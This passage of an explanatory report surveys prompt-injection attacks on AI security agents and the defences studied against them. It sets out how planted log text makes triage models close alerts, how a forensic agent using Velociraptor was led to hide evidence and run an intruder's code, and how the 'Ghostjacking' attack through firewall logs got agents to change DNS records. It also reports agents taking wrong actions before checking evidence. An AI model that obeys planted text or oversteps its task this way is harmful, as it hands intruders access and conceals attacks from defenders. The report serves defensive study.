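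The same problem arises when an intruder tries repeatedly. At the 8.4% success rate that remained after Karanjai and colleagues added their defences, ten attempts would have a 58% chance of at least one success if they were independent. But *Poisoning the Watchtower* used a setting that makes a model choose its most likely output, so identical input would usually produce the same answer, and sending a failed text ten times might work no better than sending it once.

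Planting several copies of the same log entry can make an attack less likely to succeed. In Emerging Evaluations Project's ten-log test, it lowered the success rate from 60.4% to 13.6%, possibly because the model treated the copies as noise. The copies were all in the same collection, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an intruder came back the next day. In Wolf Solutions' tests, one model rated the same attack as serious in one run and harmless in the next, so trying again can sometimes work. Changing the wording each time probably makes the attempts more independent, but each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice.

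### How a hidden alert can lead to access

Wrongly closing an alert often only helps an intruder keep access gained by other means, such as a flaw in the website. But it can also let an intruder in, even though the model grants no permissions. Suppose someone guessing passwords would find the right one after 5,000 attempts. An alert goes off after 100, and an analyst who saw it would block the address or lock the account. The intruder puts a false note in the username field of some of the failed logins, which leads the triage tool to close the alert. The guessing continues until it succeeds.

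A false address could have a similar effect. If a response tool relied on a summary like the ones Neaves produced, it might block an uninvolved computer and leave the intruder connected. A safer tool would take the address from the log field that the server fills in, which doesn't require a language model.

Many intrusions set off very few alerts, so defenders can't count on another one if the model wrongly closes the first. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, an earlier stage of detection found 39 attack cases, with 59 alerts that showed the model an attack, or about 1.5 per case. The models closed 21 to 31 of these alerts through ordinary errors, which left analysts with no alert to see in 12 to 17 of the cases. An intruder who has to hide only one or two alerts doesn't need a very reliable way to mislead the model.

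## Investigation and response agents as a way in

An agent that can run commands or change settings could give an intruder more access, whereas a triage model that wrongly closes an alert leaves them with the access they already had. Forensic agents are the clearest case, because investigating an intrusion can require administrator rights on hundreds of computers. The intruder controls at least one of those computers, so text they plant there may lead the agent to act on the others.

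### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its access rights on their behalf. Suppose a backup program can read every file on a company's server. An employee who isn't allowed to see the payroll file asks the program to restore it to a shared folder. If the program checks only its own right to read the file, the employee gets the payroll.

An ordinary program can prevent this by checking the rights of whoever made the request. An agent may be unable to identify the requester, because the analyst's request and the intruder's text reach the model as one sequence of tokens. If the model treats the intruder's text as a request, the agent carries it out with the analyst's rights.

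*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), which concerns agents on supercomputers, defines an agent as hijacked when something it reads leads it outside its assigned task, even if the user's account permits each action. In one example, a user asks an agent why a job in project A failed, and a poisoned log leads the agent to read files from project B, which the user also belongs to. The attacker does this without stealing a password or bypassing a permission check, and the system may record only a user reading permitted files.

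The agent has exceeded its task but not its account's permissions. Ordinary access controls usually enforce only the permissions, because they have no record of the task.

### From one computer to the rest of the network

Nakajima, in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia conference in 2026, demonstrated such attacks on a forensic agent. The agent used Velociraptor, a program that collects evidence from many computers and can also run commands on them. The intruder controlled one Windows computer, and Velociraptor was also connected to Linux computers. The attack had four steps:

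1. The intruder leaves text on the Windows computer in a place that investigators normally check, such as the list of programs that start on a schedule.
2. An analyst asks the agent to look for signs that an intruder has arranged to stay on the computer.
3. Velociraptor collects the list, including the planted text, and returns it to the model.
4. The model follows the text. It may change its report or use Velociraptor again, possibly on another computer.

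In another version, the text was in a reply from the attacker's web server. It reached the model when the agent investigated a suspicious connection.

Velociraptor returns results in a structured format, with brackets and labels showing where each piece of data starts and ends. Nakajima got a prompt injection past this kind of format, which people often assume resists such attacks. The injected text imitated the marks for the end of a result, so the words that followed seemed to come from outside the evidence. The fake end-of-log marker in *Poisoning the Watchtower* worked in much the same way.

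The talk demonstrated three outcomes:

- **Hide:** The agent reported that it had found no threat, although the evidence of one was in front of it.
- **Mislead:** The agent called a legitimate Microsoft update task malicious and invented reasons, which could send investigators after the wrong program.
- **Exploit:** The agent used its tools for the intruder. In separate demonstrations it gave the intruder higher rights on the Windows computer, ran the intruder's program on a Linux computer, and sent sensitive data to a service under the intruder's control.

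Exploit is the most serious outcome. The demonstrations show that an intruder who controls one computer can sometimes use a forensic agent to reach another, but Nakajima gave no success rates for it.

### The 800 trials

The quantitative test covered only Hide. Nakajima ran each of four models 50 times on each of four versions of the analyst's request, for 800 trials. The versions were labelled A to D, from least to most casual. Request A set out two steps and required the answer in a fixed form, while D asked for a quick look and a one-sentence impression.

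| Analyst's request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed form | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| B: concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 44% | 10% |
| C: brief review | 100% | 96% | 72% | 34% |
| D: casual | 98% | 74% | 88% | 0% |

Across these results, the attack succeeded in 381 of 800 trials, or 48%. That average means little because it depends on which requests the researcher chose. With Qwen3-235B, for example, the attack never worked with one request and always worked with another, so a team can't judge its risk only from which model it uses.

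Nakajima credits the fixed form with reducing the attack's success rate to about zero for every model, though gpt-oss-120B still failed in six of 50 trials. Part of the improvement may come from the sample answer in Request A, which already said that the computer was suspicious and gave reasons. A model that tended to follow the sample would have resisted the attack without recognising it. Running the same request on a clean computer would show whether it made the models call any computer suspicious, but the talk reported no such test.

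The planted text was a rather crude order that claimed to come from an administrator. Plain overrides had failed against Pasquini and colleagues' repair agents and had not changed any labels in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. Here a similar order succeeded up to 100% of the time, perhaps because of the false authority or the imitated marks. Every trial used both, so their effects can't be separated.

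The demonstrations used Qwen3-235B, which was the easiest model to fool with requests B, C and D. Nakajima chose a model that a team can run on its own computers because forensic evidence is often too sensitive to send to an outside company. That is sensible, but it means Exploit is only known to work on the weakest of the four models, all of which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

Giving the agent Velociraptor's more limited "investigator" role, which is usually enough for forensic work, would prevent the Exploit attacks. The agent could still hide evidence or mislead the analyst, since neither requires any rights beyond writing a report.

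### Planted commands that change permissions

Shah's LogJack benchmark, from April 2026, measured how often a model issues a harmful command that someone has planted, a question the forensic demonstrations left open. Of the 42 test records, 32 contain a planted command and 10 are harmless. When the eight models had permission to fix problems, the rate ranged from 0% to 86.2%.

Some of the commands would have copied data out, changed settings or given an account more permissions. In all five runs of one test, Devstral 2 attached a new set of permissions to an account, and the reason given in its output was that the log documented this as the solution. An outsider could have planted that log entry. The outsider would still need a way to use the account, but the agent would already have granted the permissions, which normally requires an administrator.

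Six of the 32 records contained commands that would have run an attacker's code, perhaps the most direct way into a system. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro each issued such a command in 29 of 30 runs, GPT-4o in 22 and Devstral 2 in 15. Neither Claude model did, even with a prompt that told the agent to carry out any fix it identified. That prompt raised GPT-4o's count to 28 but lowered Llama's to 19, which Shah does not explain.

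Some of the harmless records were reports on incidents that engineers had already solved. These reports included the commands the engineers had used, to test whether a model would run them again. Shah points out that an agent that carries out every command it finds in a log is dangerous even without an attacker.

The test software accepted any command, but many real agents have narrower tools. Shah therefore treats the results as an upper limit on the damage. However, the 32 texts were fixed and written by hand, so the test gives little evidence about an attacker who keeps rewriting a text until it works.

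### A blocked request that redirected a company's email

Four months later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far worse in a different test. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an attack that Tenet Security demonstrated at DEF CON in August 2026. An outsider plants text in a request to a company's website. Cloudflare blocks the request with its firewall and logs it word for word. When an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the planted text, changes the company's DNS records, and reports the problem as solved.

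DNS records direct browsers and mail servers to a company's website and email. An attacker who receives the company's email can request password resets from other services, so the change could give access to much more than the website. The firewall worked correctly throughout, but blocking the request also delivered the text to the agent.

The attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the agent was running Sonnet 4.6, the same model that never issued a planted command in LogJack. If "nine times out of ten" means exactly ten trials, the true rate could be as low as about 55%, which is still far above the zero in LogJack.

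The tests differed in several ways. Tenet's text imitated a security scanner's finding that needed fixing, and the agent had ordinary tools for fixing it. Tenet also had one agent rewrite an attack each time another agent refused it, using the refusal to work out what wording would be accepted. It is unclear from the press reports whether the nine-in-ten result came from text written this way. Either way, a model's perfect score on a fixed set of texts is weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

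The agent could do this only because it had permission both to read the firewall's log and to change the DNS records. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a setup that might be vulnerable, including six of the 500 largest US companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by claiming that half of those 500 companies are vulnerable. That claim seems to be based on how many of them use the products involved (42% use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, a monitoring service). A company that uses Cloudflare but has never given an agent write access to its DNS records isn't exposed to this attack.

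The Datadog version led Claude Code to run code and hand over cloud credentials. A third version used Sentry, which collects error reports from software and has its own AI agent. Sentry's agent read a false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A programming agent then acted on that conclusion and ran the attacker's code. Checking the source of the programming agent's information wouldn't have helped, because the information did come from Sentry.

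### Actuator hijacking

In an automated response system, log text can also trigger a harmful action without a request from an analyst. Nguyen introduced the term "actuator hijacking" for this in a 2026 paper. An actuator is the part of a machine that does the physical work, such as a motor that closes a valve. The attacker has no access to the security system and only needs to cause activity that the system logs. Its language model reads the log and chooses a response, and the system then blocks an address, isolates a computer or changes a firewall rule.

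Nguyen tested eight attack scenarios on a real detection and response system. Three succeeded without the proposed defence. In one, the system blocked its own network's gateway, the device that connects the network to the outside. The test used one model and one installation, so three in eight is not a reliable estimate of the success rate on other systems.

Blocking the gateway causes an outage but doesn't let anyone in. The same kind of mistake could help an intruder already inside. If the system isolates the computer that collects logs, for example, defenders can no longer see what the intruder does next. Agent-Lock, a system Addington presented at a 2026 security workshop, checks before the agent acts that the most important log and login systems will remain reachable. In a test with 50 invented incidents, it prevented high-risk actions that an unprotected agent took. Its formal guarantee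 covers an attacker who manipulates a single log, but a capable intruder may be able to write to several.

The defence in the actuator hijacking paper restricts where the details of an action can come from. The model can block an address only if it comes from a field that the system has parsed and marked as trusted, not from a free-text message or the model's own reasoning about one. None of the eight attacks succeeded against this defence. Eight is a small sample, and a defence that failed 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of stopping all eight.

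This defence also doesn't check whether the action is a good idea. If many people share one proxy, the server's log shows the proxy's address for all of them. An intruder who attacks through that proxy could get everyone else blocked, even though the address was correct and came from a trusted field.

### Agents that act before they check

Response agents make many harmful changes with little encouragement. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models as agents that could isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account. In each simulated incident, an attacker sent a phishing email, used a stolen password, moved to other computers and tried to steal data. The agent had 15 steps to investigate and respond. Each model handled 40 incidents, all containing planted text.

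| Model | Incidents with any response | Incidents with a wrong response | Average step of first response | Planted text that fitted the context | Obvious planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 15% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 15% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 20% | 0% |

The last two columns show how often planted text influenced the agent. All four models found the real attacker whenever they acted, but they often also isolated or blocked something harmless. Only 38% to 54% of their responses came after they had looked up trustworthy evidence about the target.

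Planted text probably caused only some of the wrong responses. GPT-5.2 took a wrong action in 82.5% of incidents, while even the most effective kind of planted text influenced it in only 25%. The comparison is rough because the test had no incidents without planted text. The 25% may also overstate the attacker's success. Barnes counted the agent as influenced if a tool request contained a detail that appeared only in the planted text, such as a domain name. The tools included a log search, so an agent that searched the logs to check a suspicious domain would apparently have counted as misled.

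An attacker can exploit an agent that acts too readily, since such an agent needs only a weak reason to isolate a computer. The scoring may also have overrated these agents. It capped the penalty for wrong actions and did not penalize failing to stop the attacker. DeepSeek 3.2 got the highest score despite a wrong response in 65% of incidents.

These were leading models at the start of 2026, and stronger ones have replaced them. The results don't show whether the newer ones are more careful.

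### Models that decide who gets access

An attacker's most direct way to gain access through a model would be to ask for it. Companies are starting to automate some of the work of granting access. In February 2026, Cisco announced a product that can change firewall settings without human involvement, according to *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations*, a news article from that spring. The article also describes an agent from the software company Ivanti that handles common service requests from start to finish, with built-in rules and approvals.

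Researchers have published very little on how such systems handle a dishonest request. No public test seems to measure how often planted text gets a model to approve an access request. The LogJack records with planted permission changes may be the nearest substitute, but in those tests the model was repairing a fault, not deciding whether a person should have access.

Access requests would be hard for a model to handle because applicants have to explain why they need access. A tool can't remove that explanation without losing the reason for the request, and the explanation may be a plausible lie with no instruction in it. The attacker also needs only one approval. If a model wrongly approved 2% of false requests and the results were independent, an attacker who sent 50 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. Limiting the number of requests per person would reduce that risk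 a lot, as would asking the applicant's manager to confirm the need.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* covers the related task of reviewing access after people have used it. Its simulated attacks include employees who use emergency access without an emergency, and sensitive requests that colleagues approve within seconds. Fixed planted texts had hardly any effect on the models' verdicts, but cover stories that an attacker adapted to the situation hid more attacks. This is the same pattern as with Sonnet 4.6, and it is a problem for anyone planning to let a model judge explanations.

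The study's complete system left fewer decisions to the model. Fixed rules sent 80% of the detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and an adaptive attacker failed to hide any of the seven cases it targeted. Seven cases are too few to establish a low failure rate, but the design limits what an attacker can achieve by telling the model a convincing story.

### Confirmed incidents

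As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that an attacker has used planted text to turn a security team's own AI tool against it, and none names an affected security product or describes a victim. Researchers have shown several ways to do it, and criminals are attacking other kinds of AI tools.

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reported that attackers had put malicious prompts into "legitimate GenAI tools" at more than 90 organisations to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. The headline *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations* calls these security tools, but CrowdStrike's announcement does not. The announcement also doesn't explain whether the prompts arrived inside data or whether attackers who already had access entered them directly. The article under that headline says that the affected tools could only read data, and that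 nobody has yet exploited agents with write access in production "at scale".

Some real incidents are similar. Shah cites a supply-chain attack on Amazon's programming assistant, in which someone added a prompt to the product with instructions to delete a customer's cloud storage, servers and user accounts. However, the target was a programming tool rather than a security tool, and the prompt came with the software instead of through a log.

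The false error reports from June 2026 also reached real companies, and Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) counts 2,388 exposed organisations. But Tenet's own researchers carried out the attacks, again against programming tools. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* says that nobody has confirmed any use of the later firewall-log attack outside the laboratory.

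This may change soon. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals are developing tools to plant text that AI agents will read.

The lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence of safety than it would be for most attacks, because when an agent misuses its permissions, other security software detects only an authorised program doing something it is allowed to do. In a survey of 235 heads of security cited in *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations*, 47% had seen an AI agent behave in unintended ways, and only 5% felt confident that they could contain a compromised one. Most of that behaviour was probably ordinary error. To tell an error from an attack, a team would need to have kept the text that the agent read before it acted, because the record of its commands would look the same either way.

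## Which defences have held up

Defences that limit what a tool can do have held up better than defences that try to make its model ignore planted text. Developers first tried to make models ignore the text, because they could add a warning or a filter to an existing tool without redesigning it. Many of these early defences scored almost perfectly in their developers' own tests, then failed against people who set out to break them. Even the better designs mostly prevent harmful actions, so an attacker who only wants the tool to report that something malicious is harmless can often still succeed.

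### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Developers usually test a defence against a fixed list of texts that worked on some earlier model. A real attacker can adapt by trying a text, looking at the result and changing the wording. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences this way. In some tests a language model kept rewriting the most promising texts, and in others the researchers trained a model to write attacks. More than 500 people also joined an online competition. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

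Some of the 12 defences were meant to stop users from getting dangerous answers. The table covers most of those meant to stop prompt injection. The tests differed between defences, so the table can't be used to rank them.

| Defence | Type | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Request repeated in the prompt | Above 95% |
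| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Detector that runs the agent twice | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |
| Meta SecAlign | Trained resistance | 96% |

With fixed attacks, the rates had been as low as 1% for the two prompt defences and 2% for Meta SecAlign.

These attackers had plenty of computing power, which an intruder may lack, and in the detector tests they could see the detector's score. Someone who plants text in a company's log normally sees neither the score nor the verdict, so attacks should succeed less often when the tool's output is hidden. But an intruder may be able to get a copy of the same product and practise on it, much as Skylight Cyber did with Cylance's antivirus.

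### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest defence to add is telling the model which text to distrust. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it.

Kim, Kim and Min (2026) found that a simple warning made a forensic tool much harder to manipulate. They built the tool on GPT-4o to sort emails, text messages and notes into suspicious and normal, then planted instructions in 300 messages to make 9,000 test versions. Without the warning, the model gave the label the attacker wanted in 31.3% of cases. Telling it to treat the evidence as untrusted data lowered this to 0.6% without reducing its accuracy on clean messages.

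Attacks made a normal message look suspicious in 54.1% of attempts, but made a suspicious one look normal in only 8.5%. The second figure matters more for hiding an intrusion, though false alarms can also waste a team's time. The reason for the gap is unclear, but a message that contains instructions to a model may look suspicious anyway.

The 0.6% comes from a fixed set of attacks, like the 1% that the prompt defences in the table once achieved. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, labelled fields with a similar warning protected labels fairly well against false authority but not against imitated structure. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without such defences. A common attack presented the attacker's task as something the model had to do before it could finish the user's. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this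 attack, because the model already treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

A warning costs almost nothing, so a tool should have one. It just can't be the main defence.

### Injection detectors

A detector is a separate model that checks the main model's input or output and blocks anything it classifies as an attack. Developers train most detectors on harmless prompts and known attacks. This leaves the detectors weak on unfamiliar material, including text inside logs, as Pasquini and colleagues and Shah both found.

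Attackers can also write text that looks innocent out of context. Nasr and colleagues point out that a detector strict enough to catch such text would block many harmless inputs too. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

DataSentinel and MELON both rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the input, and treats a failure as a sign that the model has followed instructions in the input. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The adaptive attacks got past DataSentinel in every case, and often got past MELON even when the attacker knew nothing about it.

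Detectors still block careless attacks. In security work they also help expose intruders, because a log entry containing instructions for a language model is a sign of a break-in. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) proposes sending each detected attempt back into the log system, where analysts can see it. A detector used this way can be worth having even if it misses most attacks, as long as the tool never treats the lack of an alert as proof that a log is clean.

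David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against using a list of forbidden phrases to detect attacks, because an attacker can reword a text in endless ways. *Poisoning the Watchtower* did not test attempts to get around its phrase filter, so an attacker who tried might succeed more often than the study suggests.

### Training models to resist

Developers can also train the main model on examples where the data contains an instruction that the correct response ignores. Meta SecAlign and an earlier method, StruQ, do this. The adaptive attacks succeeded against StruQ in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried, often with text that imitated the system's own instructions.

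They compare this to the history of image classifiers. Training on a fixed collection of attacks never protected those classifiers for long. Only training that kept creating new attacks gave meaningful protection, because the model always faced attacks that still worked against it.

*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that learns to attack other models. OpenAI used it to train those models to resist attacks. GPT-5.6 was more robust than earlier OpenAI models in all of the company's evaluations. According to *Climbing the Hill* (2026), two older automated methods found no successful attacks on leading models. This is progress since 2025, but the paper also reports that GPT-Red can still attack such models successfully.

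### How the newest models score

Human attackers can also get past models' defences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and met conditions for concealing it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

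A model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did. Texts that worked against the most resistant models also worked against other models 44% to 81% of the time, so an attacker who finds one of these rare texts may be able to use it against many models.

A rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is, because attackers can keep trying. VentureBeat reports on Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in February 2026:

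| Setting | Safeguards | Success on one attempt | Success by the 200th attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted programming task | None needed | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical interface | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface | On | – | 57.1% |

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The 78.6% rate is lower, probably because the model resisted every attempt in some situations. The first row is just as important because it shows that the same model went from complete resistance to frequent failure when given a different kind of task. One score therefore can't describe a model's safety in a security tool.

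Newer models resist attacks better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 called it the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. These claims only compare models with each other, so even the most robust model can still fail.

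The tests also differ from alert triage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Gray Swan's competition scenarios as involving harmful actions such as stealing data, destroying it or making payments. The results are therefore much better evidence of how often a response agent might carry out a planted command than of how often a triage model would accept a false note as true.

Anthropic's own audit found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. The audit covered the model's general behaviour and did not use planted logs, so the effect on triage is unknown. But false claims of authority were the most effective way to change a label in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, and better resistance to obvious commands may not help against such claims.

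### Why two tests of fixed formats disagreed

A tool can also require the model to answer in a fixed form. Nakajima credits this with cutting the success rate to about zero, although gpt-oss-120B still failed in 12% of trials. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, false authority still changed 33% of labels under a fixed format, and imitated structure distorted 38% of summaries. The two studies used the same name for quite different defences:

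| | Nakajima | *Poisoning the Watchtower* |
|---|---|---|
| What the form contained | A verdict, a confidence score, reasons and notable findings | One of a few permitted verdicts or sentences |
| When the limit applied | In the request, before the agent read the evidence | After the model had produced its answer |
| Other guidance | Two fixed steps and a sample answer that said "suspicious" | Labelled fields and a warning |
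| What the planted text asked for | A set sentence that the form had no place for | An answer that the form allowed |
| Attack success rate | 0% for three models, 12% for the fourth | 16% to 33% for labels, 24% to 38% for summaries |

The last row covers only the two kinds of planted text that were effective in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. It excludes overrides because they almost never worked under the paper's fixed format.

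The fourth row probably explains much of the difference. Nakajima's planted text contained an instruction to write a sentence reporting that the scan had found nothing. A model that kept to the form couldn't repeat this sentence, and would have had to turn it into a negative verdict with matching reasons. In the other study, the attacker wanted the model to answer "benign", which was one of the choices.

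The timing of a defence also matters. Before the agent saw the planted text, Nakajima's form had set out what to look for. The other study's limit came too late to affect how the model read the log, so it could only tidy up an answer that the false note had already influenced.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* attributes the 33% partly to a "binary choice" that pushes the model towards "benign". That explanation doesn't quite fit, because the paper's form offered three verdicts, including "suspicious". Why false authority worked better here than with labelled fields alone remains unexplained.

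Nakajima's zero-failure results also don't rule out a low failure rate. A model that failed 5% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of completing 50 trials without a failure. A better test would combine Nakajima's form with planted text that asked for a negative verdict in the correct format. Neither study included this test.

One explanation for these results is that a fixed output format limits what an attacker can make the model output, but not which permitted answer it picks. The format can keep a phishing link or a long false story out of a report, but it gives much less protection when the attacker wants one of the permitted answers, as an intruder trying to get past a triage system does.

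### Planning before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that planted text will sometimes mislead the model. It argues that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. AIOpsShield does this by removing outsiders' text. Other designs let a model read the text but keep that model out of the decisions.

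In the simplest version, the agent lists its actions before it reads anything untrusted, then carries them out. Planted text can't add an action, though it can change the contents of one. If the plan is to read today's alerts and email a summary to the manager, an intruder can't make the agent email someone else, but may be able to change the summary.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, goes further. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

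1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text. It writes a short program to do the task.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an address.
4. The software attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may read it.
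5. Before each tool call, fixed rules check these records and allow or refuse the call.

If an analyst asks such a system to find and block the address behind forty suspicious requests, a message in the User-Agent field can't make it open the firewall, because the program contains no such step. But the message might get the quarantined model to return the address of the council's own server, which the system would then block. A rule against blocking addresses supplied by that model would prevent this, but it would also reject the correct address, so the program would have to take the address from the field that the server fills in.

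In one banking example from *CapLite* (2026), an unprotected agent sent money to the attacker, but CaMeL did not. In another, planted text asked the agent only to include a certain sentence in its final answer. The unprotected agent and three of the defences repeated the sentence, but CaMeL left it out because its privileged model never read the planted text. These are single examples of how this separation works in practice.

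By Nikolaou and colleagues' count, CaMeL completed only 49 of 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in a test with no attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. In many of the other cases, the program didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. In others, the rules blocked a legitimate task. In the *CapLite* banking example, CaMeL stopped the attack but returned an empty answer, which a security tool would have to avoid treating as "no threat".

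Very small models can't write the programs CaMeL needs. With one such model, CaMeL called it 30 times and never used a tool. This is a problem for forensic teams that keep sensitive evidence on their own computers and can't run a large model there.

### Why investigations don't fit a plan

CaMeL's main gap for security work is that it protects the program but not the facts the program relies on. Suppose a program isolates a computer if an alert is real and closes the alert otherwise. If an intruder gets the quarantined model to answer that the alert isn't real, the software runs the program as written and closes the alert. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering, because the attacker picks a path that the plan already contains.

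Nikolaou and colleagues tested a related weakness with seven rules for a security operations centre. One rule requires human approval before the agent isolates a computer, and another requires it to resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. They wrote one unsafe plan to break each rule. A simplified version of CaMeL caught only one of the seven, a plan that blocked an address taken from untrusted text. It missed a plan that never isolated the infected computer, because CaMeL checks tool calls as they happen and there was no call to check.

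Their own system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before anything runs, and it caught all seven. The comparison is a bit unfair to CaMeL, since the researchers chose rules they expected it to miss. They also wrote the unsafe plans by hand rather than using planted text. But hiding an intrusion usually means getting a tool not to do something, so a defence that checks only actions will miss a lot.

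Investigations are also hard to plan. An analyst might find an unfamiliar program on a laptop, look up who installed it, discover a login from another computer, and then search that computer. Nobody could list these searches in advance, because each depends on the previous result. If the privileged model reads each result to plan the next step, the attacker's text reaches it. If it instead writes a branch for every possibility, the attacker has more paths to choose from.

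Results from agents that operate a computer's screen suggest how much overhead this protection can add. Their plans needed about ten times as many tool calls and branches as the office tasks, and around half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. Large models kept at most 57% of their normal performance with the protection in place. *Learning to Inject* (2026) objects that designs like CaMeL give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. That objection is fair for investigations but less so for routine responses, such as isolating a computer after an approved request, where the steps hardly change.

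Another design gives each document to a separate model that can return only one of a fixed set of answers. A planted message can then corrupt the verdict on its own document but not on the others. Giving each log entry to a separate model would also stop an intruder from spreading an instruction over several entries. But it would make patterns across entries, such as forty requests for missing pages, hard to detect, because each model would receive only one entry.

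### Restricted rights

Limiting an agent's rights works even if the model acts on everything an intruder writes. For example, an agent with no tool for changing DNS records can't redirect a company's email. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its rights should drop to that person's.

The rule is very demanding for a security team if applied strictly. An anonymous visitor has no right to read the company's logs or lock its accounts, so an agent that read the visitor's User-Agent field would lose those rights and could do little more than finish its report. A practical compromise is to let the agent that reads hostile text run searches and write reports, and to leave changes such as locking accounts to a separate program with its own checks.

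*PocketAgents* (2026) gives each defence agent a fixed list of what it may observe and request, and other software must validate the agent's report before it leads to any action. The design looks sensible, but the researchers did not measure its resistance to prompt injection, so how well it resists a determined attacker is unknown.

Restricting an agent's rights also makes attacks easier to notice. An intruder will probably need several tries to find a text that works, and David C advises teams to watch for failed tool calls, which may reveal the early attempts. False reports remain possible, since an agent needs no special rights to write that it found no threat.

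### Human approval under workload

Most advice ends by recommending that a person approve risky actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that this can work in theory but warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. They don't report an experiment on this, but it is plausible because many teams already leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated. An analyst who received 200 approval requests in an eight-hour shift would have 2.4 minutes for each, even if they did no other work.

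The model's explanation can also make a bad request look reasonable, as with Pasquini and colleagues' repair agent and Wilson's triage agent, though neither study measured whether people would believe it. The closest evidence about people comes from Ranade and colleagues' test, in which ten professionals could not tell fake threat reports from real ones. They judged reports rather than approval requests, but the result suggests that experience alone offers little protection against fluent text.

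Nakajima suggests that the reviewer check whether the response has the right format, whether it contains suspicious commands, and whether it stays within the expected scope. These checks could catch an agent that tries to run an intruder's program, but a false report of "no threat" would pass all three.

Approval works better when the reviewer can check the evidence without relying on the model's account of it. In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) advises analysts to have the agent cite the tool output behind each finding, then to confirm that this output is in the log and to test important claims with a second method. Analysts should also check that the agent hasn't reported a failed tool as having found nothing. Zeltser reserves approval for a few risky steps, such as uploading a file, installing a tool or running the malware. This seems more realistic than asking a person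 to approve everything.

Models can help defend against attacks by asking for clarification more often. In the experiments for *Learning to Inject*, Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly did this before acting, which disrupted a test that expected it to act at once. The paper suggests training models to ask before sensitive actions. But each question adds to someone's workload, and a triage tool would not ask before wrongly closing an alert, because it would not treat that as a sensitive action.

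### Whether the problem can be solved

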